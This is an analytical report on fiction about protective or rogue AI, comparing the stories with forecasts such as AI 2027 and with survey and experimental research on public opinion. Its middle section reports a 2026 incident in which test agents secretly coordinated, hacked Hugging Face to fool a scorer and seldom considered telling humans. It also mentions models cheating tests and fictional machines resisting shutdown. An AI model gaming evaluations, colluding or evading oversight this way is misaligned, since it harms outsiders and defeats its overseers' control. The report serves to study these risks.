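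The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin makes a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which is that technology advances enormously within a few years in the race ending, yet only the machine seems to benefit. He argues that people with comparable tools might be able to protect themselves against a biological attack, though he concedes that some of the defences he proposes would be unrealistic in today's world. One reply is that people in *AI 2027* get their new tools from the machine that plans to kill them, so Buterin's defence needs some tools that the machine doesn't control.

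On the book's website, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared* accepts that better security could help, such as requiring laboratories to check the DNA they make. But extra time helps only if people use it to change course.

Lawfare finds the main claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven. The claim depends on how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Even a sympathetic *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong would add "probably" before "dies" in the title.

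### Grading the pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, compared the scenario's first year with what happened. The project, which Kokotajlo founded, was grading its own predictions, though it published the individual scores. The project found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the scenario's general descriptions were on schedule.

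| Prediction for 2025 | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. A simple average gives 75 per cent, but nearly half of the predictions concern computing power, so the project averaged by category instead. The length of coding task an AI can usually complete was almost exactly on pace with AI 2027's original model, but reached only 66 per cent of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error.

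The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. AI Futures Project (2026) comments that the scenario's score on this is arguably too harsh, because its starting estimate for early 2025 was too high and there was real progress during the year.

Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI with the AI Futures Project and another group, analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. Respondents expected the best AI to score 88 per cent on the software test by December, but it reached 81. They also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading companies earned.

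If progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), it also changes the plot by giving OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind. This returns to Christiano's main worry, a conflict in which rival machines would lose too much by waiting.

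None of these marks applies to the ending. A company's revenue shows how quickly its products are spreading, but not whether a later machine would leave people any land. There is some evidence about what such a machine might value. The authors mention an OpenAI model that cheated on its tests and wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. That supports their claim that training can reward the wrong behaviour, but a machine that cheats on a test may still care enough about people to spare them.

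AI 2027 has two endings, which share the same story until the committee votes in October 2027. Even if all its predictions for 2025 had been correct, they would have supported the ending in which people stay in control as much as the other one.

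## Which storytelling choices inform and which mislead

The table compares twelve machines on what their makers told them, what they inferred, what was scarce and where the main fault lay.

| Machine | What its makers told it | What it inferred | What was scarce | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The humanoids | Serve, obey and guard people | Forbid every risk and operate on the unhappy | Nothing | Instruction |
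| The Machines | The Three Laws | Protect themselves for humanity's sake | Nothing | Instruction, if Calvin's guess is right |
| VIKI | The Three Laws | Kill some people and confine the rest | Nothing | Forecast, with no rule against killing |
| Colossus | Defend the country or prevent war | Rule by threat | An island, which it chose | Instruction |
| The computer in *Logan's Run* | Unknown, perhaps to keep the city in balance | Everyone must die at 30 | Places in the city | Premise |
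| A.L.I.E. | Make life better | There are too many people | Resources, in her view | Instruction and premise |
| MOSS | Apparently, preserve civilisation | Leave the Earth and save the embryos | Shelter, time and fuel | Doubtful forecasts, perhaps its values |
| Mother | Care for humanity, by her own account | Replace people with better ones | Nothing | Unclear |
| Prime Intellect | The Three Laws | Move everyone into a simulation | Computing power | Instruction |
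| CelestAI | Satisfy values through friendship and ponies, with consent | Upload everyone | Matter | Instruction |
| Consensus-1 | Help everyone flourish | People are in the way | Land | Values |
| Sable | Solve problems for its makers | It can do more without its constraints | Matter and cooling | Values |

Scarcity matters less than the plots suggest. Only in *The Wandering Earth* is there too little for everyone for reasons other than the machine's choices or mistakes, and even there MOSS may have caused some of the later crises. Logan's neighbours could have gone outside, A.L.I.E. could have handed out contraceptives, and Colossus picked its own island. In the other four stories that involve a shortage, the machine's own plans cause it. The remaining four machines kill, confine or demote people when nothing is scarce.

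Nearly all twelve act on a conclusion that nobody else has checked. Becca did check A.L.I.E.'s and locked her up, but A.L.I.E. got out.

The main cause of failure in these stories has also changed. The humanoids and Colossus roughly follow their instructions, but the instructions are bad. Consensus-1 and Sable, from 2025, never share their makers' purpose, so better-worded instructions would hardly have helped. This follows a change in how people build AI. Sledge wrote a directive into a brain, whereas OpenBrain trains its models and hopes they absorb its Spec.

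### Ultron, Harlan and Skynet

*Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) also mostly fits the pattern. The inventor Tony Stark wants a program that will guard the Earth so that he and his fellow superheroes can retire. Ultron wakes up, looks through human history on the internet and almost at once turns against the superheroes. He later lifts a city into the sky, planning to drop it like an asteroid so that humanity must evolve or die out. No shortage forces this choice. Part of the fault lies in the instruction, since an empty planet would be peaceful, but Ultron also resents Stark, and a better instruction might not have changed that.

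In *Atlas* (2024), the android Harlan expects people to ruin themselves and the Earth. He plans to kill most of them with a captured ship's warheads and let the survivors start again under his guidance. His forecast resembles VIKI's, and his plan for a fresh start resembles Mother's. All three let nobody check their forecasts.

In *The Terminator* (1984), the computer Skynet runs America's defences and attacks humanity to protect itself when its operators try to switch it off. It isn't trying to save anyone, so it gives viewers no argument to check for mistakes. They can still learn not to give a computer control of missiles. *Colossus* teaches the same lesson, but also shows how a sensible-sounding order could lead a computer to use those missiles against people.

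### Speeches and verdicts

VIKI's speech gives viewers an argument they can question, and a film has few other ways to show a machine's reasoning. But such speeches may lead viewers to expect a dangerous machine to announce its real reasons while people can still stop it. Mother, by contrast, gives two false accounts of herself before one that may be true.

*Ex Machina* (2014) has no speech in which the robot explains its reasoning. In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, a radio discussion of films about killer AI, science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel says the film scares him most because he realises at the end that he never knew what the robot was thinking. Anyone supervising a machine might have the same trouble. The drawback of leaving out the speech is that the audience can't examine the robot's reasoning.

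Many of the speeches condemn humanity. Agent Smith, a program in *The Matrix* (1999), tells a prisoner that "human beings are a disease", and VIKI, Ultron and Harlan roughly agree. These speeches are partly persuasive because people do start wars and poison rivers. But they also imply that people could escape the danger by behaving better, and better behavior wouldn't have helped the islanders Colossus evicted or anyone living where Consensus-1 wanted a factory.

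The verdict on whether humanity deserves to survive also draws attention to a question few people in the real debate are asking. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens humanity's survival. The guests, who aren't a representative sample of the public, differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about such things as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, which a film about what humanity deserves would not settle.

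### One brain, switched on overnight

Putting an AI in a single machine in a single building gives the audience something to watch and gives the hero a target. It also makes responsibility clear, as in *I, Robot*, where VIKI is behind the events in Chicago. But software is easy to copy, and viewers brought up on such films may think that someone can always stop an AI by shutting down the right machine. *I Am Mother* avoids this mistake, because shooting one of Mother's bodies doesn't stop her. *Age of Ultron* partly avoids it. Ultron spreads through the internet and into hundreds of bodies, until another artificial being shuts him out of the network and the heroes destroy the bodies one by one.

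A single mind also never argues with itself, so people can't exploit a quarrel between machines or get caught in one.

Sudden awakening is a related shortcut. A soldier in *The Terminator* says Skynet "decided our fate in a microsecond", and in the sequel it becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29. The exact time is memorable, and it makes the reasonable point that a fast machine could act before people could meet to discuss it. But a sudden awakening leaves no warning signs for anyone to notice or ignore. It also makes awareness the source of the danger, though the plot doesn't need awareness any more than the plot of *Colossus* does.

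The humanoids arrive more slowly, through free trials and property deeds, and a reader can see several points at which the town might have refused. *AI 2027* is told month by month. This makes it duller than *The Terminator*, but it lets the reader see the staff find evidence of sabotage before the machine is too strong to stop.

### No alternative, then a rescue

A real shortage can make a story morally serious. The lottery in *The Wandering Earth* raises the question of how to choose fairly when half of humanity can't get into the underground cities, a problem goodwill alone can't solve. But viewers may get used to accepting the size of the shortage as given. A writer who wants a massacre can set the food supply so low that the machine's decision to kill looks harsh but correct. In real life, somebody has to count the food, and they might count wrongly or overlook another source nearby.

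In *The Matrix*, machines use human bodies as batteries because they need energy. Brumfiel complains that this makes no thermodynamic sense. A body can't give off more energy than it gets from food, so the machines would get more energy by burning the food.

Stories about heroes can also inform. Peiqiang and his son find a plan that MOSS hadn't considered, which is a good reason to let people speak before a machine gives up on them. But audiences almost never see the attempts that fail. Suppose machines turned on people in a hundred worlds and people won in two of them. Studios would set most of their films in those two, and someone who knew the worlds only from the films would think the odds were excellent. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. He wrote that this wouldn't be much fun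 to watch, though it might be likelier than a successful fight against robot soldiers.

Most of these stories also leave out the institutions that might have prevented the trouble. Sledge, Lawrence and Becca build their machines with almost no oversight, and no inspector, insurer or court intervenes. This makes the story shorter, and readers care more easily about a lone inventor than about a committee. However, it gives them little idea of what could prevent the trouble besides a wiser inventor.

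The 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* is probably the most useful scene in any of the stories, because readers can ask what might have changed one vote and produced a tie, such as a treaty with China or a law requiring the company to stop.

### Evidence from things that never happened

In the NPR discussion, presenter Scott Detrow says of giving power to AI that "we saw the movie" and that *The Terminator* laid out the result very clearly. He is partly joking, but he is using fiction as evidence.

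In 2007, long before he helped write the Sable story, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against using fiction as evidence. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, on the site Read the Sequences, says that few viewers take a film for a prophecy, but that they treat it more like history from another planet: "The movie is not believed, but it is available." He caught himself doing the same. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about computer implants, Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional person.

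He also objects that novelists can't write "I don't know". A forecaster can say there is a 30 per cent chance that the hero is holding a sword and a 20 per cent chance of a crowbar, but a novelist has to choose one object. Each choice leaves out the alternatives, and readers remember all the chosen details together under one short name.

The bundle then shapes the discussion. Yudkowsky measures this effect in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If it takes 100 bits to single out a scenario, someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped about 98 of them. They have narrowed an enormous number of futures to roughly four without any evidence, and will argue only about which of those four to expect. Yudkowsky thinks the worst damage comes from people relying on other authors' imaginations instead of using their own.

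Adding details to an event can make it seem more likely, even though they make it less likely. In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in the coming year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than a thousand. The second group gave higher estimates on average, although every flood in California is also a flood in North America. The earthquake gives the flood a cause, which makes it easier to picture.

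A plot adds many such details. Suppose a story needs ten things to happen in turn, and each has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11 per cent. A reader who finds every step convincing may think the story probable, when it would fail about nine times out of ten. With twenty steps the chance is about 1 per cent.

One reply is that many paths can lead to the same outcome. If ten independent stories each had a 10.7 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.893¹⁰, or about 68 per cent. This is how Yudkowsky and Soares can doubt every detail of Sable's rise and still be confident about the ending.

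But the stories are rarely independent. If all ten require a machine to escape its makers' control, and that has a 20 per cent chance of happening, then the chance that at least one story comes true is at most 20 per cent. Adding more stories that require the same step doesn't raise that limit. So someone who relies on this reply has to argue for the shared steps separately.

Fiction can also suggest that something is possible, but this is weak evidence because an impossible story can seem coherent. In *The Matrix*, machines use people as a power source, although people would take in more energy as food than they gave off. Stories are better at exposing assumptions, such as the belief that a machine ordered to guard people from harm would leave them free to live as they like. In "With Folded Hands", humanoid machines follow such an order and take away people's cars and novels. One consistent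 counterexample is enough to show that the order doesn't guarantee freedom, even if nobody ever builds a humanoid, but it doesn't show how often machines with such orders would behave that way.

### Asking a model what the robot should have done

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, tried to measure how far fictional AIs depart from what people want. The researchers asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, and it listed 824 films, series, novels and scientific books. For each important moment, the model then described the situation, recalled what the machine did and invented some better and worse alternatives. It worked entirely from memory. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers.

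People scored only a small part of this material, 51 questions with 264 answers. The questions came from *2001*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and Bostrom's non-fiction book *Superintelligence*. Three raters marked each answer as desirable, undesirable or neutral, and the main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

| Who decided or judged | Agreement with the raters |
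|---|---|
| The fictional machines | 21.2% |
| Random answers | 52.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without written rules | 79.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the Three Laws after one automatic revision | 95.8% |

The figure for fictional machines mostly reflects what writers find interesting, and they have little reason to build a scene around a ship's computer that opens the door when the crew asks. The comparison with Gemini is also uneven, because the study scored each fictional machine on what it did and Gemini on how it judged a list of answers. Gemini's task was easier with rules, when it only had to judge whether an answer broke them, than without rules, when it had to judge whether the answer was desirable. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old.

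The most relevant result for protective AI comes from a harder test, in which the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad. Agreement under "Do what is best for humanity" fell from 91.0 to 44.4 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Under a list of 128 much more specific rules, it was still 92.3 per cent. A short aggregate goal evidently relies on the machine already having a sound idea of what is best, which many of the machines in these stories may not have.

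The researchers also had a model label the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. Misread instructions were the most common reason, at 14.8 per cent, followed by utilitarian calculation at 14.6 per cent. Self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent. If the labels are roughly right, science fiction contains more errors like VIKI's than like Skynet's. But the model doesn't reliably recall the AIs' motives. It wrote a question in which Skynet launches its missiles to preserve life on the planet, which turns Skynet into a protective AI. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge the mistake.

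They conclude that plots about misread instructions don't match modern AI, since the model recognises what people want. They also think a machine with broad intelligence is unlikely to turn everything into paperclips. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because Gemini never had to do anything, and a machine can know the right answer without acting on it, like the child who pushed everything under the bed.

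### Seven hundred agents and a test score

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI did something close to that. The company was testing their hacking skills on exercises, some of which were impossible to solve because of a design mistake. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the exercises.

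At first, people outside the company thought the agents wanted to steal the answers. Platformer acknowledges in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that it repeated this version. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days studying the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had produced those answers, so they looked for information to help them fool it.

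METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. Around 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Some also wanted to help other agents or were just exploring. None of the seven motives METR lists is a view about humanity, such as its wars or its right to survive. METR's findings don't support Detrow's suggestion on NPR that today's agents are beginning to think along the lines of Agent Smith's speech.

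The agents often knew that they were breaking the rules. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. When one asked the others for permission to email a researcher from a hacked account, another objected that this would be deceptive, and the first dropped the idea. But METR found only three to six transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent even considered telling a human.

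The incident has little in common with *The Terminator*. Nobody reported a moment of awakening, and OpenAI says its agents had been using similar message boards in training since May. No single agent controlled the attack, although a few assigned much of the work. The attack faded after the main coordinators all stopped running at about the same time, and METR doesn't know why they stopped.

The agents did reason somewhat like the protective machines in fiction, which sacrifice some people to save more. Agents urged others to ruin their own chances on the test to get information for the group, and one argued that the sacrifice "saves hundreds", meaning hundreds of other agents with exercises to pass.

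The closest fictional parallel is probably Agent-4, whose training often fails to distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, and two co-authors point out that if an agent couldn't solve its exercise, it got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one cause, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a report in Fortune. If so, the mistake was an ordinary specification problem, because cheating might help and carried no extra penalty.

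This one incident was enough to prove, as no story could have, that separate agents can organise a large project that nobody gave them, and that they can harm outsiders without hostility and while knowing that they shouldn't. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that if someone had posted the events as fiction, readers would have dismissed them as "too on the nose".

The incident can't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the message board, but over 90 per cent of those active on the main board before the attack took part in it. Which figure matters more depends on how often future agents will find each other. METR did not study whether these agents would have done something worse, how training had produced their behaviour, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. AI models did much of the work of classifying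 the agents' motives, and the investigators had no time to check it closely.

There is some sign of a wider pattern. California has sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that the company admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but disclosed only 27, according to NBC News as reported in SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. These are allegations, and even if the count were confirmed, no one could work out a rate without knowing the number of tests.

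People close to the incident have drawn very different conclusions from it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Clément Delangue, who runs the company the agents attacked, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that threatens humanity's existence near zero. Both figures are personal judgments. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) makes this point about Delangue's and adds that measuring such failures doesn't produce a rate for future catastrophes.

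## What stories do to public opinion, officials and AI models

Cotra and Delangue disagree about a real attack that both know well. Most people have much less knowledge to draw on, and many had seen films about AI long before they used AI themselves. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), by Kelley, Yang and colleagues, cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

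### Slow influence and quick influence

The American communication researcher George Gerbner developed cultivation theory from the late 1960s. According to the theory, people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television shows it. Later researchers found that the kind of programme often matters more than the number of hours watched. The theory implies that someone who watches many films in which machines revolt may come to think of revolt as normal behaviour for a machine, even if none of the films argued that it was.

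*Narrative transportation* is absorption in a story, which can lower an audience's resistance to the story's claims. A viewer of *I Am Mother* who is wondering what Daughter will find behind the next door in the bunker has little attention left for asking whether a machine could raise a child.

Cultivation should build up over years and appear as a difference between people with different viewing habits, so surveys are suited to studying it. Experiments are suited to transportation, which should have an effect soon after a single story, and a stronger one on people who were absorbed in it. Interviews can't measure either effect, but they can show how people use films when they talk about AI.

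### Sixty students in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected.

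The students easily imagined bad futures, describing cities in flames, machine dictatorships and people hiding in small groups. About a third just named a film and assumed the interviewer would know the rest. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

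The descriptions of good futures were short and vague. Healthcare would improve, everyone would be safer, and robots would cook, clean and wash up. This is roughly what the humanoids offer the people of Two Rivers in "With Folded Hands". One student described much the same future as a bad one, in which machines do everything and people sit at home feeling useless, as in *WALL-E*.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories to borrow from. That is plausible, but the interviews can't establish it because they included no students who had grown up without the films. Another possible explanation is that bad futures are easier to describe, since one disaster is enough to ruin a world, while a good world needs many things to go right at once. The same difficulty might explain why screenwriters prefer disasters.

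The students rarely took the films as forecasts. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most of the others thought it exaggerated something true, and they tended to put the worst outcomes one or two hundred years away. A few decided that films so relentlessly gloomy must be unfair to AI, and became more positive about AI in response.

Students in the second group, most of whom had used ChatGPT or a similar tool, relied less on films and worried more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Since they were different people from the first group, some of that change may come from who took part.

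### What surveys find

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 and found that people who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to expect it to take over the world. If films made people afraid of AI, this group should have been more afraid. Only 228 of all respondents thought AI could take over the world, while 624 thought it could replace human jobs.

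Believing that films show AI realistically may matter more than watching them. Among people who thought entertainment shows AI realistically, 24 per cent said AI could take over the world, compared with 19 per cent of those who thought it unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report a significant relationship, but on the counts they print for these two groups, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Their test may also have included the many people with no opinion about realism. Leaving out people who were neutral about the future of AI, 83 per cent of those who found the films realistic were optimistic about it, against 64 per cent of those who found them unrealistic.

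The survey also asked about individual titles, including *I, Robot*, which has a protective AI. About 51 per cent of those who rated the film called its portrayal of AI realistic, compared with 35 per cent for the *Terminator* films. Of those who rated *I, Robot*, 23 per cent called the portrayal positive, 20 per cent negative and 45 per cent a mixture. It is hard to know what they had in mind, because the film has a likeable robot, Sonny, as well as VIKI.

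Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, questioned a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. When asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Thirty-five people named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and 15 named *I, Robot* or its star, Will Smith.

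How often people watched science fiction predicted changes in their support for AI over the six months only in combination with other habits. The table gives the support that the researchers' model predicts for the autumn, on a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly in favour).

| Other habit | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
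| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science fiction fans who followed the news became friendlier to AI, while those who talked about technology with friends and family became more hostile. Brewer and colleagues had predicted the effect of the news. Of 114 news stories from that period, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger out of control, so a fan who read the news might have concluded that Skynet was far-fetched. The researchers made no prediction about how conversation would combine with watching science fiction, and suggest that frightening machines may be more fun to discuss. Neither explanation deserves much confidence, because adding all three combinations they tested raised the share of differences in opinion that the model explains only from 48.5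 to 49.3 per cent.

A February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults asked about mind uploading, which CelestAI offers to everyone. People who watched more science fiction were more willing to support developing the technology, even though television has shown uploaded people as prisoners and torture victims as well as happy couples. Absorption didn't explain this link, but it was associated with greater support for making other planets habitable and a stronger belief that people will manage to develop both technologies. Perhaps even a nasty story can make people want an invention more by helping them picture it.

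### Why a correlation doesn't settle it

None of these surveys shows that watching films changed anybody's mind. People who already like technology may choose to watch science fiction, or a third factor, such as being young, may make people keen on both. Brewer and colleagues partly address this by measuring viewing before opinion and adjusting for age, education, politics and several other differences. But fans may still differ from other people in some way the survey didn't measure.

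A survey can also miss a real effect. "Science fiction" includes both Skynet and the helpful android Data in *Star Trek*. Suppose friendly machines raise a viewer's support for AI by 0.3 points and hostile ones lower it by 0.3. The support of a fan who sees equal amounts of both doesn't change overall, so the survey shows no effect even though every film had one.

An influence that reaches everybody is even harder to detect. If *The Terminator* made all Americans slightly more nervous about AI, including those who know it only from jokes, heavy and light viewers would be equally nervous, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect. The Budapest student who hadn't seen the film but felt its influence may be an example. A better comparison would be with people who have never heard of Skynet, but there are probably few of them left in most rich countries.

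### Labels, packets and a film about a robot

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. Several concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and critics have accused the campaigners of exploiting fears that come from films. The political scientist Charli Carpenter reports that support for a ban campaign was the same whether the question mentioned "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons". She concludes that people fear the weapons themselves.

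Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested the influence of science fiction more directly in an experiment published in 2018 with "Yes and No" in its title. They describe it in an article for Good Authority, a political science site. People who watched more science fiction had more reservations about developments in robotics, but this finding is another correlation, because the researchers had not assigned the films.

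Pictures seem to affect opinion of AI mainly when the accompanying text agrees with them. In a 2021 experiment that Brewer and colleagues describe, people read a text presenting AI either as progress or as a danger out of control, and saw pictures of either helpful robots or menacing machines such as Skynet and Ultron. Support for AI was highest among people who got the hopeful text with the helpful robots, and lowest among those who got the alarming text with the menacing machines. Obozintsev found even less effect in a thesis experiment on how texts frame AI. Text that combined hopes with worries produced stronger positive emotions, but Obozintsev detected no other effect on opinion.

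Fiction usually gives machines desires and intentions, so it would matter if describing AI in human terms were enough to change people's views. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) with 718 Americans, who read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half read a version that used human terms, saying for example that nobody understands how the models "think", and the rest read the same material reworded to avoid them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about blame for harm done by AI, possible loss of control over it, jobs, safety testing and its effect on society. When the two technologies were analysed together, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on all but one measure, for which it was inconclusive.

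Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for this result, which means the data fit a change in opinion about 147,000 times better than no change. The readers also lost some confidence in safety testing, but this result is less secure because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. The result was inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, the question most relevant to the fiction in this report.

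That packet was non-fiction, and Hou and colleagues compared its readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers. Their study shows that a text can shift some opinions within an hour, but not how long the shift lasts or whether a novel would do the same.

In one experiment, some participants watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and others watched a different film. The first group came away with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are. People with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to buy or use one. These results held two weeks later. So a science fiction film may make a strange technology more familiar and more welcome, at least when the robot is a main character.

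Frightening fiction may affect people's political attitudes as well as their fear. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories, none of them specifically about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. A questionnaire that measured only fear and cynicism would not have detected this effect.

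Science fiction therefore doesn't always make people afraid of AI. Some viewers borrow a film's images without accepting its predictions, some react against the film, and some come away wanting a robot.

### The experiment nobody ran

None of these studies tests the effect of a story about a protective AI. The closest example is Ultron, whom Stark built to guard the Earth, but the 2021 experiment used pictures of him and not the plot. Nader and colleagues showed small groups of students and staff clips from *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, *2001* and the game *Portal*. They used the groups' discussions to write survey questions and didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

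Results about killer robots may not apply to stories in which a machine harms people while trying to protect them. Such a story might leave its readers no more afraid of robots, but more suspicious of orders such as "keep everyone safe". It could also persuade them that the machine was right. Some readers of *Friendship Is Optimal*, a horror story, read it as wish-fulfilment.

Researchers could test how these stories affect readers by randomly assigning people to read "With Folded Hands", a killer-robot story of similar length, or a story without machines. They could ask readers how frightened they were and whether they think a machine built to protect people would be safe, then ask again a month later.

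### Reagan asks a general about *WarGames*

Officials might act on a story because it worries them, or because it worries their voters. A Royal Society project made this distinction about misleading stories, according to *AI-powered narrative building for facilitating public participation and engagement*. There is much less evidence that either happens. Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, complains that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and international policy but rarely check it by observing policymaking.

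The most famous example is *WarGames*, which opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983. In the film, too many men in the missile silos refuse to launch during a drill, so officers hand control of the launch to a computer, much as the president does in *Colossus*. A teenager breaks into the computer from his bedroom, thinking he has found a new game, and nearly starts a nuclear war.

President Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David the day after it opened. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot to his advisers and a group of congressmen at a White House meeting about missiles the following Wednesday. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and said, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." In September 1984 Reagan signed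 NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

Records confirm the screening and the directive, but accounts of the conversation come from the memories of people who were there. The directive doesn't mention the film and came fifteen months after the screening. Computer specialists had been warning about the same weakness since the 1960s. Reagan's question may well have sped up the directive, but a similar one might have come anyway.

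A 1984 House committee report on a computer crime bill does mention *WarGames*, citing it as a realistic picture of what a home computer could do by dialling other machines automatically. This is better evidence that officials used the film, though the citation doesn't prove that the film won any votes for the bill.

In both cases, officials took the film as a warning about break-ins, not as evidence that computers would try to start wars. The warning was sound partly because the writers had done their research. According to Kaplan, they asked Willis Ware, one of the specialists who had been giving such warnings, whether an outsider could get into the system, and he said it was possible. Ware's concern then reached a president through the film, and the president had a general check it.

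### Biden watches *Mission: Impossible*

The more recent and weaker example is the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. Its villain is the Entity, an AI that tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who had watched it with him, said that if Biden wasn't already concerned about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

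Reed was there, so his account is good evidence that Biden saw the film and that it made an impression on him. But Reed doesn't say that it caused the order, and the dates make this unlikely. The film opened on 12 July. On 21 July, when seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, the administration announced that it was already developing an executive order. It had published a proposed bill of rights for AI in October 2022, nine months before the film opened.

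The order required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests, a rule that someone worried about the Entity might well want. It also covered discrimination, consumer protection, workers and the labelling of AI-generated content, which play little part in the film.

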